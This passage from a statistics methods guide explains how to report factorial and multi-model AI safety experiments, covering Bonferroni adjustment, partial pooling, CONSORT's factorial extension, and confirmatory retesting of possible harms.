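The table applies the fourth step to the filter and critic example. The adjusted intervals are simultaneous, meaning that in at least 95% of experiments all four contain their true values. With four effects, Bonferroni's method extends each interval 2.5 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

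| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, no critic | −15 | −21.2 to −8.8 | −22.9 to −7.1 |
| Filter, with critic | −10 | −16.2 to −3.8 | −17.9 to −2.1 |
| Critic, no filter | −10 | −16.2 to −3.8 | −17.9 to −2.1 |
| Critic, with filter | −5 | −11.2 to +1.2 | −12.9 to +2.9 |

An accurate summary is that the critic lowered the unsafe rate by 7.5 points on average, with an interval from 3.1 to 11.9, and that the experiment was too small to tell whether the critic's effect depends on the filter.

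If the developer used matched seeds, the report should show an interval for the difference between cells. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that when the same subjects appear in two conditions, the error bars for each condition don't show how precise the difference is. This also applies when two cells share seeds.

### Partial pooling on a small table

Reading results cell by cell ignores the information that the other cells provide about each cell's effect. Using the main effect for every cell has the opposite problem, because it ignores differences between cells. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each cell's estimate towards the average, and moves noisier estimates further.

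The usual model has two equations, which *Meta analysis with a single trial* sets out for medical studies. For the filter's effect on model j, they are

true effect on model j = average effect + deviation of model j

estimate for model j = true effect on model j + error

The deviations have variance τ² and the errors have variance s². The pooled estimate is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

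Suppose a developer tests the filter on eight models, with 20 runs per cell. Each estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so s² is 10.

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Pooled estimate | Pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | −13.2 to −0.8 | −5.0 | −9.6 to −0.4 |
| B | −6 | −12.2 to +0.2 | −4.5 | −9.1 to +0.1 |
| C | −6 | −12.2 to +0.2 | −4.5 | −9.1 to +0.1 |
| D | −4 | −10.2 to +2.2 | −3.5 | −8.1 to +1.1 |
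| E | −4 | −10.2 to +2.2 | −3.5 | −8.1 to +1.1 |
| F | −3 | −9.2 to +3.2 | −3.0 | −7.6 to +1.6 |
| G | −1 | −7.2 to +5.2 | −2.0 | −6.6 to +2.6 |
| H | +7 | +0.8 to +13.2 | +2.0 | −2.6 to +6.6 |

The average of the eight estimates is −3 and their variance is 20. Error alone would give a variance of 10, so the developer attributes the other 10 to real differences between the models. That makes w = 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5, and each estimate moves halfway to −3.

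The pooled estimates suggest that the filter has a modest benefit on most models. Whether it harms model H is uncertain, because that model's raw estimate of +7 is surprising next to the other seven and is probably partly due to chance. Someone who reads only the raw estimates would conclude that the filter helps model A, harms model H and has no effect on the other six.

Eight models are too few to estimate τ² well. The data are compatible with a τ² from zero to about 70, so the pooled estimate for model H could be anywhere from −3 to about +6. The pooled intervals in the table do not account for this uncertainty, so they are somewhat too narrow. A fuller analysis would put a probability distribution on τ and test whether the results depend on the distribution chosen.

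Reynolds used partial pooling in a test of three AI judges. Each judge labelled the same 54 responses twice, once with the expected behaviour for each item and once without it. For one judge, withholding the expected behaviour lowered agreement with Reynolds's own labels on policy compliance by 16.7 points, the largest drop in the study. Partial pooling reduced that estimate to 9.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 25.7. The estimated average drop was 5.2 points, with an interval from −8.5 to 21.6. Halving or doubling the scale of the distribution for the spread between judges made little difference to the shrinkage. The benchmark has only 18 items and the human labels came from one person, so the results are weak evidence about AI judges in general, but the analysis kept Reynolds from presenting the largest drop as the main finding.

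Partial pooling assumes the developer has no reason to expect one model to differ from the rest. If model H were the only one trained mainly on Japanese text, moving its estimate towards the others could hide a real problem. The developer should then include language as a factor.

### How medical trials report the same things

Medical researchers already have a standard for reporting factorial trials, *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023). It adapts CONSORT, a checklist that many medical journals use for trial reports. The team surveyed 104 panellists from 14 countries in three rounds and settled the wording after a 15-person meeting. The extension changes 16 of the checklist's 37 items and adds one.

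Its main requirements match the first three steps above. Researchers state which groups form the main comparisons and report each effect with its precision. They also report the size and precision of the interaction for each primary outcome. Under the new item, they report outcomes, harms and dropouts for every treatment group (the medical term for a cell), so that readers can see whether an interaction has affected the results. Researchers using the original checklist were already asked to separate prespecified analyses from exploratory ones, and advised to report yes-or-no outcomes in both absolute and relative terms.

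Kahan and colleagues also warn against using an interaction test to choose the analysis. Suppose the developer wants to know what the critic adds to a system with the filter, and reports the simple effect if the interaction is significant and the main effect otherwise. The true simple effect is −5 points. With 20 runs per cell, the interaction will not be significant in about four experiments out of five, and the reported effect in those will average −7.5 points. In the rest it will average −1.9 points, because the interaction is significant only when its estimate is too large. The developer should choose the contrast in the plan and use the interaction only to judge claims that one tool's effect depends on the other.

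The extension's only guidance on multiple testing is that researchers who consider it an issue should report how they dealt with it. That may be enough for a trial with two drugs and four groups, but AI researchers can easily produce a table with 96 cells. They also have to report what each seed changed, which has no direct equivalent in a trial where every patient is a different person.

### When a correction hides a real harm

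Strict corrections make real effects easier to miss, which matters especially in safety work. *Statistical Gems and Cautions*, advice from the statistical board of a dental journal, notes that researchers often criticise Bonferroni's method for this. Suppose the filter does nothing in 47 of the 48 comparisons but raises the unsafe rate by 10 points in the other one. An experiment with 20 runs per cell has an 89% chance of finding the harm without a correction, but only a 45% chance with Bonferroni's. Partial pooling also weakens the signal, as it did for model H. An operator who uses the affected configuration would much rather get a false alarm than miss the harm.

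The developer can keep most of that sensitivity by retesting any cell that looks bad. If a comparison shows a significant harm without correction, the developer repeats it with fresh seeds under a new registered plan. On average, the 47 harmless comparisons produce 1.2 false alarms. Suppose each repeat has 64 runs per cell and confirms the harm only if the 95% interval lies above zero. It will almost always confirm a real 10-point harm, so the overall chance of finding that harm stays at about 89%. The chance of confirming at least one false alarm is about 3%. The original experiment takes 48 × 2 × 20 = 1,920 runs, and the repeats add about 270 on average.

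The second experiment has its own estimand, the filter's effect in that one configuration, which is estimated from the new runs alone. It therefore doesn't repeat the mistake of rerunning only the cells that failed, provided the new result doesn't replace the old one in the original table.

The new plan should set the sample size by the smallest harm that matters, because the estimate that first suggested harm is probably too large. When the true effect was 3 points, significant estimates averaged 7.8. A developer who planned for an effect of 7.8 points would use 26 runs per cell and have only a 19% chance of detecting the real effect. If the second experiment found nothing, the developer might wrongly dismiss the harm. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a preprint, describes the same sequence in drug trials, where an inflated first result leads to a confirmatory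 trial that is too small. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) shows more generally that researchers who judge from a significant estimate expect too many of their results to replicate.

Repeating the experiment with new seeds won't reveal a fault that both experiments share, such as a judge that makes more mistakes in one cell than in the others. The new plan should therefore also include new tasks and a blind check of the judge's labels.

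The developer also has to decide whether to leave the filter on until the new results arrive. For model H, the pooled estimate is +2 points, so switching the filter off would probably reduce protection only slightly. If the pooled estimate still showed a clear benefit, it would make more sense to leave the filter on and run the second experiment quickly.
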